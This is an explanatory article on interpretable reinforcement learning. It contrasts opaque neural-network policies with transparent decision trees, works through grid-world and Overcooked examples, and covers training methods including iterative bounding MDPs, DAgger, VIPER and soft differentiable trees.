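# Interpretable reinforcement learning for agents that live and work among people: opaque and transparent policies

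## What makes a learned policy opaque or transparent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from rewards. It tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually shifts toward behaviour that earns more, without being shown the right move. The result is a policy, a rule that picks an action for every situation the agent can meet. Researchers have used this method to train programs that play Go and video games or control robots. In most of this work the policy is a large neural network, and a person who inspects it sees only numbers.

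Interpretable reinforcement learning is the study of policies that a person can read. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Glanois, Weng and colleagues, 2021) lists the usual reasons for wanting such policies. Engineers can inspect and debug them before deployment, and can check that they rely on meaningful relations in the data rather than accidental ones. Readable policies also make it easier to settle who was responsible for an accident, such as one involving a driverless car.

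### The Markov decision process

The standard formal model of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states S, each a full description of the situation at one moment, and a set of actions A. A reward function R assigns a number to each action in each state. A transition function T gives the probability of each possible next state after the agent acts, and a starting distribution gives the probability that an episode begins in each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so anything from the past that still matters must be included in the state. For example, if a pot of soup needs five more time steps on the stove, the state must include a timer. If the agent sees only part of the state, as a robot with one camera does, the process is partially observable, and what the agent receives is called an observation.

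A policy, written π, maps states to actions. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) gives the two standard forms. A deterministic policy returns one action for each state, π(s) = a, while a stochastic policy returns a probability for each action, π(a|s), and the agent samples its action from those probabilities.

The return is the total reward that the agent collects over an episode, usually with later rewards discounted. With a discount factor γ (above 0 and at most 1), the agent's objective is to find the policy with the highest expected return:

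J(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here E is the average over all random outcomes. The agent does not know R or T in advance and has to learn from experience which actions bring reward. The formula does not refer to the form of the policy, so two policies that choose the same actions have the same return, even if one can be written in a few lines and the other fills a hard disk.

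### A tree and a network for the same task

Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026), in *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes*, work with a task small enough to solve by eye. The world is a square with sides of length 2, cut into four cells. The state is the pair of coordinates (x, y) at the centre of the agent's cell, so the upper-left cell is (0.5, 1.5). The agent can move in four directions. Every action earns 0 except an action taken in the bottom-right cell, which is the goal. One optimal policy is:

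*If x ≤ 1, go right; otherwise, go down.*

A reader can check the rule by hand. Suppose an action in the goal cell earns 1, the agent stays there once it arrives, and γ is 0.99. An agent that starts in the goal gets a return of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. The rule reaches the goal in one move from either neighbouring cell, for a return of 99, and in two moves from the upper-left cell, for a return of 98.01. No route is shorter, so no policy does better. An agent that always went down would never leave the left column if it started there, and would earn nothing.

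The rule is a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action. This tree has a depth of one, with a single test at the root and two leaves. A larger tree first tests whether x ≤ 1 and then, in the left column, whether y ≤ 1. It sends the agent down from the upper-left cell and right from the lower-left one. That route also takes two moves, so the larger tree earns the same return but takes longer to read. Kohler and colleagues count the one-test tree as the most interpretable of the optimal trees because it has the fewest nodes, although Q-learning, a standard algorithm, found it in only about 3% of runs when they trained it to build the tree directly.

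A neural network can solve the same task. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function to the next layer. A small network for the grid might take in x and y, send them through two layers of 64 units, and output four scores, one for each direction. The agent then moves in the direction with the highest score. This network has 4,612 adjustable numbers. After successful training, it sends the agent right in the left column and down in the right column, so somebody watching the agent could not tell whether the tree or the network was in control.

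The difference appears when someone tries to read the two policies. No single weight in the network stands for "left column". The boundary at x = 1 results from 132 weighted sums, one for each unit, so a person who wants to know what the agent would do at x = 0.9 has to run the arithmetic, and the answer covers only x = 0.9. The network is an opaque policy, meaning that a person cannot usefully follow its computation from input to action, even with every number in view. The tree is a transparent policy because its form lets a person follow how it reaches an action. This distinction is separate from secrecy, since a company can keep a transparent policy secret, and publishing an opaque one in full does not make it easier to understand.

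### Interpretability and post-hoc explanation

People can replace an opaque policy with one they can read, or keep it and add an account of what it does. Glanois and colleagues use separate terms for these approaches. They define interpretability as a passive quality of the model itself, and explainability as something people do to a trained model from outside, usually with another method. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, makes nearly the same distinction with two questions, "how does the model work?" and "what else can the model tell me?"

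In the grid world, a program could produce a post-hoc explanation of the network by changing x and y slightly and recording how the four scores change. It might report that the agent went right mainly because of x, which would be correct for this network. But the program has only sampled the network's behaviour near one point, and Kohler and colleagues warn that methods of this kind approximate the underlying model and may misdescribe its computation. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation correctly describes what produced the action. The problem does not arise in the same way with the tree, because the text the person reads is the rule the agent executes.

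Post-hoc accounts can be useful, though they are not guaranteed to be accurate. Lipton points out that people are in the same position as the network. They explain their decisions in words after the fact, and others find the explanations useful even though nobody can inspect the mechanism in their brains.

Researchers often train a small decision tree to imitate a neural network. The tree is a transparent policy if it then controls the agent, but a post-hoc explanation if the network still does. In the second case, the tree may be wrong about the policy wherever it disagrees with the network.

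Saulières reviewed more than 250 papers and found no agreed way of classifying them. Many researchers treat "interpretable" and "explainable" as synonyms, and others use "intrinsic explanation" to mean a policy that people can read as it stands. Saulières counted 54 works on learning such a policy directly, in forms such as rules, decision trees, graphs, equations and programs, and another 34 on fitting a readable model to an opaque policy.

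### Simulatability

Lipton's strictest test of transparency is simulatability, which requires that a person be able to take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation to the output in reasonable time. The test applies to a particular model rather than its whole family, so calling trees transparent and networks opaque is a convenient shorthand that fails for very large trees and very small networks.

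Lipton notes that simulatability can refer to the effort of working out a single decision or the effort of taking in the whole model. Both are trivial for the one-test tree, but the second grows much faster as trees get deeper. A full tree with a depth of 20 needs only 20 tests for any one decision, which a person could do in a few minutes, but it has 2²⁰ leaves, more than a million, which is too many to read. Such a tree may be enough for an investigator who wants to know why the agent made a particular left turn. It is hardly more useful than a network to a safety inspector who has to rule out that the agent ever turns left into traffic, at least without a computer to do the checking.

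A very small neural network can solve the grid world with less to read than most trees. Suppose a single unit computes h = x − 1, and the network scores "right" as −h and "down" as h and omits the other two directions. At x = 0.5 the scores are 0.5 and −0.5, so the agent goes right; at x = 1.5 they swap, and it goes down. Glanois and colleagues accept that no class of model is simulatable as such, and Lipton argues that deep trees and unwieldy rule lists can be less transparent than compact networks. How much a person can handle in a "reasonable" time is a matter of judgement, but human limits are narrow enough that Lipton expects the disagreement to span only a few orders of magnitude. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) deals with this by capping the depth of its decision trees. Researchers can also measure both kinds of effort, for instance by counting nodes or timing readers.

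Even a small policy can be opaque. A tree with two tests is hard to understand if the tests concern the brightness of pixel 4,017, because the reader doesn't know what that pixel means for the task. Such a tree lacks what Lipton calls decomposability, which requires each input, parameter and calculation to make intuitive sense by itself. Randomness also makes a policy harder to interpret. Kohler and colleagues restrict their study to deterministic trees partly because interpreting a stochastic policy is still an open problem.

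### Agents among people

Unlike the agent in the grid world, which is alone, a socially situated agent acts among people or other agents who affect its results and are affected by it. The term had a weaker meaning in earlier robotics research. In *A Survey of Socially Interactive Robots*, Fong, Nourbakhsh and Dautenhahn (2002) used it for robots that perceive and react to a social environment, and required only that these robots distinguish other social agents from objects. They used "socially embedded" for robots that also interact with people and have some awareness of conventions such as turn-taking, and noted that other researchers used "socially situated" differently.

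Krishna, Lee and colleagues (2022) brought the term into reinforcement learning in *Socially situated artificial intelligence enables learning from human interaction*. Their agent asked questions about people's photographs on Instagram to get better at recognising what was in a picture. They modelled the task as a Markov decision process in which the transition function includes how people react. The reward was a weighted sum of whether people were willing to answer a question and whether the answer taught the system something new. Over eight months the agent interacted with 236,000 users, and its recognition performance rose by 112%. Versions that pursued only one part of the reward soon stopped getting replies or stopped learning. Knowing about pictures is not enough for such an agent to succeed, because its return also depends on which questions strangers find worth answering.

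When people are part of an agent's environment, it matters who is trying to understand the agent. Suppose a hospital robot carries supplies and decides which ward to serve first. A nurse who loads it and works alongside it is its partner, because they share a task and must anticipate each other. A visitor who meets it in the corridor is a bystander, who shares no task with it and probably has no training. A patient whose medicine comes late because the robot served another ward first is subject to its decisions, and may never see it. The technician who sets its limits, monitors it and can stop it is its operator.

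Robotics has older lists of this kind. Scholtz (2003), in *Theory and Evaluation of Human Robot Interactions*, distinguished supervisors, operators, mechanics, peers and bystanders, and observed that robotics experts had built most interfaces for other experts. The list has no obvious place for the patient. Lipton, discussing new European Union rules on algorithmic decisions, comes closer to the patient's case. He argues that an explanation is useful to an affected person only if it makes claims that could turn out false and offers a way to have the decision changed if they are false.

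Glanois and colleagues concede that what is intelligible may differ completely between an end-user, an engineer and a legislator, and they adopt the engineer's point of view for most of their survey. That is reasonable for a survey of methods, but it means that a policy they call interpretable may not be intelligible to everyone who encounters it. For example, a printed decision tree may be just what a technician needs, but a visitor in the corridor will never look at it.

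### Overcooked, a kitchen for two

Much of the research on agents with human partners uses the same simplified version of the commercial video game *Overcooked*, which Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two players each control a chef in a grid kitchen. They fetch onions from a dispenser, put three of them in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each delivery earns both players a reward of 20, and they try to deliver as many soups as possible before time runs out. At every step, a player can move in one of four directions, stay put, or "interact" with whatever is in front of the chef. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) specifies that neither player moves when both try to enter the same cell.

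The five original kitchens require different kinds of teamwork. In Cramped Room the chefs constantly get in each other's way, and in Coordination Ring they have to circulate without blocking each other. Asymmetric Advantages gives each chef an edge at a different job. In Forced Coordination neither chef can serve a soup alone, and in Counter Circuit the chefs do best by passing onions across a counter instead of carrying them around it.

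The game is a Markov decision process with two decision-makers. The next state and the shared reward depend on both players' actions, so the return depends on both policies, and one chef's policy can be called optimal only with respect to a particular partner. Carroll and colleagues describe a typical failure. The agent stands at a pot that still needs an onion, while the human stands near a finished soup and the dishes. Because of the layout, the best plan is for the human to add the onion and the agent to deliver the soup, but the human is about to pick up a dish and deliver the soup instead. An agent that expects its partner to play optimally also heads for the dishes, and the pot stays unfilled.

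Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, count over 700 papers that use the game Overcooked to study coordination with unfamiliar partners. They trained a group of agents separately, each with itself as partner, and compared what the agents did in the Counter Circuit layout when holding an onion just below the right-hand pot and facing left. Some preferred to move left, and others to turn up toward the pot. Each habit can work well with a partner that shares it, so a good score doesn't show which habit an agent has, and a person who joins the game cannot know in advance which one to expect.

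The game is a narrow test of understanding because the human in it is always a partner who shares the agent's goal. Its results do not automatically apply to a bystander or to someone who wants to contest a decision.

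## Why does most reinforcement learning research use opaque policies?

Researchers who train an agent to control a robot or play a video game such as Overcooked usually use a neural network as its policy. Custode and Iacca (2024) observe in *Social Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* that most of the literature concentrates on opaque models, which they think limits the use of reinforcement learning where the stakes are high.

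The literature on readable policies is small. Saulières lists 54 works that learn such a policy directly. Ten of them learn a decision tree, and 20 concern hierarchical policies, which divide a task into subtasks, but only 12 of those 20 focus on interpretability. The whole survey covers 238 papers on explainable reinforcement learning up to 2024, whereas Zhang and colleagues counted more than 700 that use the game Overcooked alone. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) listed interpretable reinforcement learning among ten grand challenges. Two years later, *Evolutionary Optimization of Decision Trees for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Custode, 2023) still described it as "left behind" while the rest of interpretable machine learning made progress.

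### From tables to deep networks

Early reinforcement learning did not need networks. Q-learning, which dates from 1989, can work with a plain table. The table holds one number Q(s, a) for each action in each state, an estimate of the return from taking that action and acting well afterwards. After every step the algorithm corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

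Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and α sets how much of the error to correct. In the four-cell grid world the table has 16 entries, and anyone can read the policy by finding the largest number in each row.

Tables stop working when there are too many states. A grey image of 84 by 84 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has more than 10¹⁶⁹⁰⁰ possible versions, so an agent that plays from the screen will hardly ever see the same state twice. It needs a rule that carries over from one state to similar ones. One option is a linear rule, which scores each action with a weighted sum of a few features, such as position and speed. Another is a decision tree, which UTree, an algorithm from 1997, grew during training. It stored the agent's experiences in the leaves and split a leaf when the records suggested that two leaves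 would predict the return better. Topin, Milani and colleagues (2021) point out in *Iterative Bounding MDPs* that such methods depend on their own internal data structures, so they can't incorporate a neural network. Custode and Iacca add that these methods scale badly.

In 2013 a team at DeepMind replaced the Q-learning table with a deep network that took in the pixels of Atari games and gave a score for each joystick action. Neural networks had worked in reinforcement learning before, notably in backgammon, but this one needed no hand-made description of the game. Deep networks have since been the usual choice for any task with a large or continuous set of states.

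### Gradients and pixels

A network's output changes smoothly with its weights, so a tiny change to one weight in the grid-world network shifts the four scores by a tiny amount. Calculus gives the rate of change for all 4,612 weights at once, and this list of rates is called the gradient. The training program uses the gradient to move every weight a small step in the direction that improves the result, and repeats this thousands or millions of times.

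A decision tree has no useful slope of this kind. The one-test tree compares x with 1, and the cell centres lie at 0.5 and 1.5, so any threshold between those two values produces the same actions and the same return. If the threshold drops just below 0.5, the agent goes down everywhere and never reaches the goal from the left column. Small adjustments therefore have no effect until one of them ruins the policy. Changing which feature is tested, or adding a test, can't be done in small steps either. Kohler, Akrour and Preux repeat a conjecture by Glanois and colleagues that interpretable policies are all equally hard to train because they are not differentiable, meaning that they have no usable gradient. That seems too strong, since a linear rule can be readable and has a usable gradient, but it does apply to trees and short programs.

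The gap is wider when the input is an image. A network can learn from raw pixels to detect a ball wherever it appears on the screen, while a tree that tests pixels one at a time would need separate branches for every place the ball could be. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, avoided this problem by using a version of the Atari games that supplies a list of objects instead of the screen image. Custode used a vision module to detect the objects and pass them to a separate decision module. Either way, someone has to build the part that turns pixels into objects before a readable policy can use them.

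### Benchmarks and software

The standard test environments measure only a policy's return. For each environment they use, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues list the score above which researchers consider it "solved". In CartPole, one of the most common, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright and earns a point for every time step, up to 200 in a widely used version. A tree with a depth of two and a network with thousands of weights can both score 200, so they tie on a leaderboard. Custode notes that people also avoid interpretable models because they expect worse performance.

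Networks also have better software support. Public libraries contain tested training code and collections of trained agents, and Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues downloaded the networks they needed. Graphics processors carry out the large array operations that networks consist of. Most good software for trees fits them to labelled examples, but a reinforcement learning agent has no labels because nobody tells it the right move. Researchers often get round this through distillation, in which they first train a network, itself an opaque policy, and then use its actions as the labels.

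### No agreed measure of interpretability

A benchmark could score readability alongside return if researchers agreed on how to measure readability. *Structure in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, gives no formal metric because such metrics may be subjective and behave differently across environments.

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues find faults in the stand-in measures of interpretability that others have tried. One is the number of nodes in a tree, but a single decision passes through only a few of them. Some researchers have called trees more interpretable than networks because a computer can verify them faster, but the verification programs for the two are so different that the times are hard to compare. Run times are also hard to compare if one policy runs on a graphics processor and the other runs line by line.

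Their solution is to rewrite every policy as plain Python that does one operation after another, then measure the seconds it takes to choose an action and the bytes it takes to store. The time stands for working out one decision and the size for reading the whole policy, the two kinds of simulatability that Lipton described. Before the rewriting, policies of the same type got nearly the same score even when one had far more parameters, which contradicts what user studies have found about trees of different sizes. However, the size in bytes doesn't measure whether the variables mean anything to the reader.

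In *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023) use language models to score how interpretable a program is. One model explains the program in words, and a second tries to rebuild it from the explanation. The score measures how similarly the two programs behave. In a real-time strategy game, deliberately obscured versions of programs scored lower than the originals, as expected. They also remark that nobody had systematically evaluated the interpretability of such programs before, although they are often presented as interpretable. The test is cheap compared with a user study, but it measures what a language model can follow, which may be much more than a tired technician can follow.

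The direct way to test policies or explanations is to give them to people. Saulières found a user study in 55 of 238 papers, or 23%, and 55 papers also compared their method's explainability with another method's. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) reports a far lower figure for explainable AI as a whole. Suh and colleagues found 18,254 papers and read the 253 whose titles or abstracts used phrases such as "user evaluation". Of these, 128 had tested something on people, which is 0.7% of the total. This is probably too low, because the search missed papers that described their user studies in other words. Suh and colleagues allow for a tenfold error, which would raise the share to 7%. They also cite an earlier review in which 17 of 25 papers on explainable reinforcement learning had no user testing. The reviews of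 explainable reinforcement learning suggest that roughly a quarter to a third of papers in that field involve users.

The quality of the tests varies. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part, and in many of them the evaluation was only a yes-or-no question about whether participants found the method explainable.

### Iterative bounding Markov decision processes

A researcher who wants a decision tree as a policy has to do without the usual tools and find a way to train the tree from reward. Topin and colleagues proposed treating the building of the tree as a reinforcement learning problem, which they called an iterative bounding Markov decision process, so that existing algorithms could solve it.

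The method starts from an ordinary task, such as the grid world, and records what the agent has found out about the current state as a lower and an upper bound on each feature. The full state is (s, o), where s is the original state and o = (L₁, U₁, …, Lₚ, Uₚ) lists the bounds on its p features. The agent can take any of the original actions, or it can ask whether feature j is at most v. A question leaves s unchanged and tightens one bound. If the answer is yes, Uⱼ drops to v, and otherwise Lⱼ rises to v. An original action changes s and gives a reward as usual, and it resets all the bounds to their widest values. A question gives a fixed reward ζ (zeta), normally a small penalty.

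Suppose the agent starts in the upper-left cell of the grid, at (0.5, 1.5). The bounds on both coordinates are 0 and 2, which give no information about its position. It tests whether x ≤ 1 and receives ζ, and the bounds on x tighten to 0 and 1. It moves right, and the bounds return to 0 and 2. It repeats the test, which is now false, so the bounds on x become 1 and 2. It then moves down and reaches the goal, having used the one-test tree twice.

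This works only if the policy chooses its action from the bounds o, without seeing the coordinates s. An agent that could see the coordinates would have no need to ask about them. Under this restriction, each set of bounds corresponds to one node of a tree, and a short program can write the tree. The program starts at the widest bounds and looks up the policy's action there. If it is an original action, the program writes a leaf, and if it is a question, the program writes a test and repeats the procedure for the tightened bounds on each side. The policy can be a neural network during training, because the finished tree reproduces its choices exactly and replaces it.

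The first results were good. Over 50 trials on CartPole, the three versions of Topin and colleagues' method averaged between 198.7 and 200 points with trees at most two levels deep. In a simulated production task, their trees were about four levels deep and earned almost the same reward as trees nearly six levels deep that imitated a trained expert.

### Acting on partial information without memory

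Kohler, Akrour and Preux showed that an agent restricted to the bounds is in a partially observable process, because the coordinates it cannot see still determine what happens next. Agents normally handle this with memory. For example, an agent that remembered moving right on its last move could infer that it is now in the right column. A tree cannot do this, because it starts from the root at every move. The task is therefore to find the best deterministic, memoryless policy, one that always responds to the same observation with the same action.

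Michael Littman proved in 1994 that this problem is NP-hard, even for someone who knows every transition probability and reward in advance. This means it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. Trying every policy soon becomes impractical as the problem grows. The grid world has nine possible sets of bounds and six actions (four moves and two questions), which gives 6⁹, or about ten million, memoryless policies. Adding a third coordinate, with one more question, would raise the number to 7²⁷, more than 10²². But Littman's theorem covers partially observable processes in general, and tree-building problems are a special kind, so it does not prove that all of them are hard.

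Learning by trial and error avoids listing all the policies, but Q-learning assumes that an action has a fixed value in each state. This assumption fails if the algorithm is given only the bounds. The value of "go down" at the root is then an average over all the cells where the agent might be, and that average depends on how the agent has been moving. Changing the action at one set of bounds can therefore change the values at all the others.

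The grid world shows how this misleads the algorithm. Topin and colleagues gave questions a separate discount factor close to 1, so that asking cost almost no time. Kohler, Akrour and Preux discount a question like any other step, and an agent in the goal cell gives up a reward of 1 every time it asks. The one-test tree then comes out as the best deterministic policy only if asking earns a bonus, with ζ between 0 and 1. For ζ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the average returns over the four starting cells are roughly these:

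| Policy | Average return |
|---|---|
| Always go down | 49.8 |
| Ask questions forever | 50 |
| Ask whether x ≤ 1, then move | 73.9 |
| Choose right or down at random, never ask | 98 |

The random policy does better because it soon reaches the goal and then collects 1 at every step. Algorithms that search among random policies, as policy gradient methods do, therefore tend to move away from the tree. They also tend to move toward the policy of always going down, which earns 99 from the upper-right cell, compared with about 74 for the tree, although it earns nothing from the left column.

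### What the training runs produced

Kohler, Akrour and Preux trained each algorithm 100 times at each of 100 values of ζ between 0 and 1. They tested Q-learning, the related algorithm Sarsa, a policy gradient method, and an "asymmetric" version of each that can use the hidden coordinates during training but not afterwards. None of them found the one-test tree often. The algorithms usually produced a tree with no tests, which repeats one move forever, as Q-learning did in almost all of its 100 runs at ζ = 0.5. The asymmetric versions of Q-learning and Sarsa found the one-test tree more often than the plain versions did. When the researchers set ζ outside this range, so that a trivial policy was optimal, the algorithms found it consistently.

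A separate comparison fixed ζ at 0.5 and varied the training settings, such as the learning rate and the amount of exploration, with ten runs of a million steps for each combination. Q-learning found the best tree about 3% of the time, and an optimal policy about 50% of the time when it could use the coordinates. Both figures are averages over good and bad settings, which is why the success rate was only half even on the easy version of a four-cell problem. With ordinary settings, Q-learning solved the plain grid world consistently over 100 runs. With the best settings, asymmetric Q-learning and asymmetric Sarsa each found the best tree in all ten runs, but the researchers had to search 768 combinations to find those settings, for a problem whose answer they already knew.

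They also repeated the CartPole experiment, where the best version of the direct method averaged 139 points out of 200, far below the original results. A typical tree that imitated a network scored 185. The best trees from the direct method reached about 175, so it could find good trees but did not do so reliably. The original paper did not explain how it limited tree depth, so the new team had to try several possibilities, which may account for some of the difference.

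### Why classification escapes

Decision trees have long been a standard tool for classification, the task of labelling examples, and reinforcement learning can build them too. *Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs* (2023) shows that the partially observable problem becomes fully observable when the underlying task is classification. Kohler, Akrour and Preux give the same argument. In this task, each state is an example, each action is a label, and a correct label earns a reward of 1. The next example is drawn uniformly at random, whatever label the agent chooses.

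The agent's actions therefore do not affect which examples it meets. Suppose there are four examples, two red ones with x below 1 and two green ones with x above 1. At the widest bounds, the label "red" is right half the time. Once the agent has learned that x ≤ 1, that label is right every time. These proportions come from the data and stay the same however the agent behaves, so the bounds contain everything the agent needs to predict its reward and can serve as the state of an ordinary Markov decision process. In the grid world, by contrast, an agent that keeps going down will mostly be in the bottom row when it returns to the root, and one that keeps going right will mostly be in the right column.

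Kohler, Akrour and Preux ran their algorithms on a four-example task of this kind with 200 values of ζ and consistently found the optimal trees. The trees and algorithms were much the same as in the grid world, so partial observability probably caused the failures there.

### Direct methods that remain open

The result concerns one way of training a tree from reward, in which the agent builds the tree one test at a time. Other direct methods fix the tree's shape in advance and smooth its tests so that gradients can be used to train it. If the transitions and rewards are fully known, a planning program can compute a shallow tree without trial and error. Kohler, Akrour and Preux advise researchers to work on fixed-shape trees or imitation, because they consider further attempts to overcome partial observability a poor use of effort. Their evidence comes from one tiny grid and CartPole. The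 perfect scores of the tuned asymmetric algorithms are some evidence against their advice.

Evolution is another direct method, and it needs no expert network. Custode and Iacca start with a population of trees, use Q-learning to choose the action at each leaf, and breed new trees from those that score best. Each leaf still lumps many states together, so the values that Q-learning estimates there can still lead to poor choices of action, but selection depends on how well the whole tree performs. The drawback is the amount of computation, because every tree has to play. If 100 trees each play 10 episodes per generation, 50 generations take 50,000 episodes. Custode and Iacca reduce this by letting all the trees learn from some shared episodes, in which each tree proposes an action and the program picks one of the proposals at random. With 10 shared episodes per generation and 3 individual ones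 per tree, the total falls to 15,500, while each tree learns from 13 episodes per generation instead of 10. On six standard tasks, their method cut computation by 43% to 76%.

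## How are transparent policies trained?

An agent that builds a decision tree from reward, one test at a time, often ends up with a tree that has no tests, so most researchers use other methods. Some train a tree to imitate a trained network. Others replace the tree's hard tests with soft ones so that they can train it by gradient descent, or evolve whole trees. A readable policy also needs inputs that a reader understands, and researchers have recently begun to get these from language models.

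### Distillation

The simplest version of distillation records the states an expert, usually a trained network, encounters and the actions it takes. CART, a standard algorithm from 1984, then fits a decision tree to these pairs. It adds one test at a time, always choosing the one that best separates the actions.

This simple version, behaviour cloning, trains the tree only on situations the expert encountered. If an expert driver always keeps to the middle of the lane, the records contain no example of a car near the kerb. The tree copies the expert imperfectly, so sooner or later it lets the car drift toward the kerb, where it has no labels to go by and its next mistake is likely to be worse.

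DAgger, an algorithm from 2011, deals with this by letting the student drive. The expert plays the first round, and each later round has three steps:

1. The current tree controls the agent, and the program records the states it visits.
2. The expert labels each of those states with the action it would have taken.
3. The program adds the new pairs to all the earlier ones and fits a new tree.

After the last round, researchers usually keep the tree that scored best. In a 2025 comparison of policy types, Kohler and colleagues fitted about 40,000 small policies and found that behaviour cloning did worse than DAgger on both simple control tasks and simulated robots.

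DAgger treats every disagreement with the expert as equally bad. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, changed this with an algorithm called VIPER. It uses the expert's estimates of Q(s, a), the return from taking action a in state s and following the expert afterwards. V(s) is the return from following the expert right away. VIPER gives each state the weight

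w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where the minimum is over all actions. The weight is the most that one wrong action can cost in that state. If V is 10 and the worst action is worth −90, the weight is 100. If the worst action is worth 9.5, the weight is only 0.5. VIPER then draws a new training set in proportion to the weights. If the agent visited both states equally often, the first now appears 200 times as often as the second, and CART uses its tests mainly to get the first one right.

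The four-cell grid world shows why this matters. Suppose the expert goes down from the upper-left cell and right from the lower-left one, and the student may use only one test. With γ = 0.99, the weights are:

| Cell | Expert's action | V | Value of worst action | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | Down | 98.01 | 97.03 | 0.98 |
| Lower left | Right | 99 | 97.03 | 1.97 |
| Upper right | Down | 99 | 97.03 | 1.97 |
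| Goal | Down | 100 | 100 | 0 |

No tree with one test can copy this expert in all four cells, but three policies match it in three. One always goes down, another goes right if x ≤ 1 and otherwise down, and the last goes right if y ≤ 1 and otherwise down. Always going down does very badly from the left column, while the other two are optimal. A learner that counts disagreements scores all three the same. With VIPER's weights, the loss is 1.97 for always going down, 0.98 for the x test and 0 for the y test, which disagrees with the expert only in the goal cell, where every action is equally good.

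The weights also have a theoretical basis. Bastani and colleagues prove that the return a student loses, compared with the expert, equals the sum of V(s) − Q(s, a) over the steps of an episode, where a is the student's action. The guarantee for plain DAgger allows a loss that grows with the square of the episode's length, while the guarantee for the weighted method grows only in proportion to the length, provided the student is accurate in states where mistakes would greatly reduce the return. However, the proof requires a different kind of learner from CART, so for trees the method is a rule of thumb. The weight also assumes the worst possible action, so it exaggerates the danger when the tree's actual mistake is mild.

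When an expert network produces only a probability for each action and no Q-values, VIPER uses the logarithm of the probability instead. With two actions, the weight is about 4.6 if the network gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and 0 if it gives them 0.5 each. This weight measures the network's confidence, which may not match how much the choice of action matters.

Bastani and colleagues tested VIPER on the Atari game Pong, giving it the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle instead of the screen image. VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes to reach a perfect score of 21, while DAgger needed 7,967. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger needed 3,459. Later results are mixed. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, found no benefit from the weights in Pong, possibly because they used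 a different kind of test or limited tree size in another way. In the 2025 comparison, the weighted method did best on Atari games. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees, though smaller than DAgger's, do not achieve the best performance for their size.

Distillation tends to produce trees that are too big to read as a whole. VIPER's tree for a simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes. Bastani and colleagues mainly wanted trees that a computer could check, and they demonstrated this on a toy version of Pong in which the player only has to stop the ball from getting past a paddle at the bottom. VIPER produced a 31-node tree that played perfectly in test games, but a verification program searched all the permitted starting positions and found one from which the tree could lose. If the ball started near the edge, the paddle moved back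 and forth and might miss it. The researchers added one test at the top of the tree, and the program then proved that the new tree never loses the toy game. Each check took less than five seconds.

The student also inherits the expert's strategy. Topin and colleagues point out that distilled trees perform poorly when a tree cannot approximate the expert well. Because the expert was not trained to be simple, it may use a strategy that only a huge tree can reproduce, even if a simpler one would get just as much reward. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends this distillation method to teams of agents.

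### Trees with soft tests

A differentiable tree gets a useful gradient by letting each test come out partly true. Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, trained such trees from reward. For a single feature x with threshold φ, the soft version of the test "x > φ" is

μ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(x − φ)))

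where α sets how steep the change is. In the grid world, let φ = 1 and α = 4. In the left column, where x = 0.5, μ is 0.12. The tree then mixes its two leaves, with a weight of 0.12 on "down" and 0.88 on "right", and the agent picks its action with those probabilities. If the threshold moves to 1.1, the weight on "down" falls to 0.08. The expected return changes slightly as well, so gradient methods can improve the threshold in small steps.

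Soft trees are hard to read because every leaf contributes to every decision and, in Silva and colleagues' version, each test compares a weighted sum of all the features with a threshold. Silva and colleagues therefore harden the tree after training. They keep only the feature with the largest weight in each test, dividing the threshold by that weight, and only the most likely action in each leaf.

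Hardening can change the policy a great deal. Suppose a soft test checks whether 0.6x + 0.5y is above 0.8. The hardened test drops y and checks only whether x > 1.33. The upper-left cell, at (0.5, 1.5), passes the soft test with a sum of 1.05 but fails the hardened one. In Silva and colleagues' experiments, hardening lowered the average score only from 500 to 499.5 in the cart and pole task, but from 97.9 to −88 in Lunar Lander, where the agent fires engines to set a spacecraft down gently. A landing depends on position, speed and tilt together, which probably explains why tests on single features did so badly there.

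The training algorithm can also affect whether a soft tree learns the right threshold. Silva and colleagues studied a chain of four states in which the best threshold was 2.5. With Q-learning, the update to the threshold became zero at five values, only one of which was right, so training could stall at a bad one. With a policy gradient method, the update became zero only at about 2.465. They therefore recommend policy gradients for soft trees.

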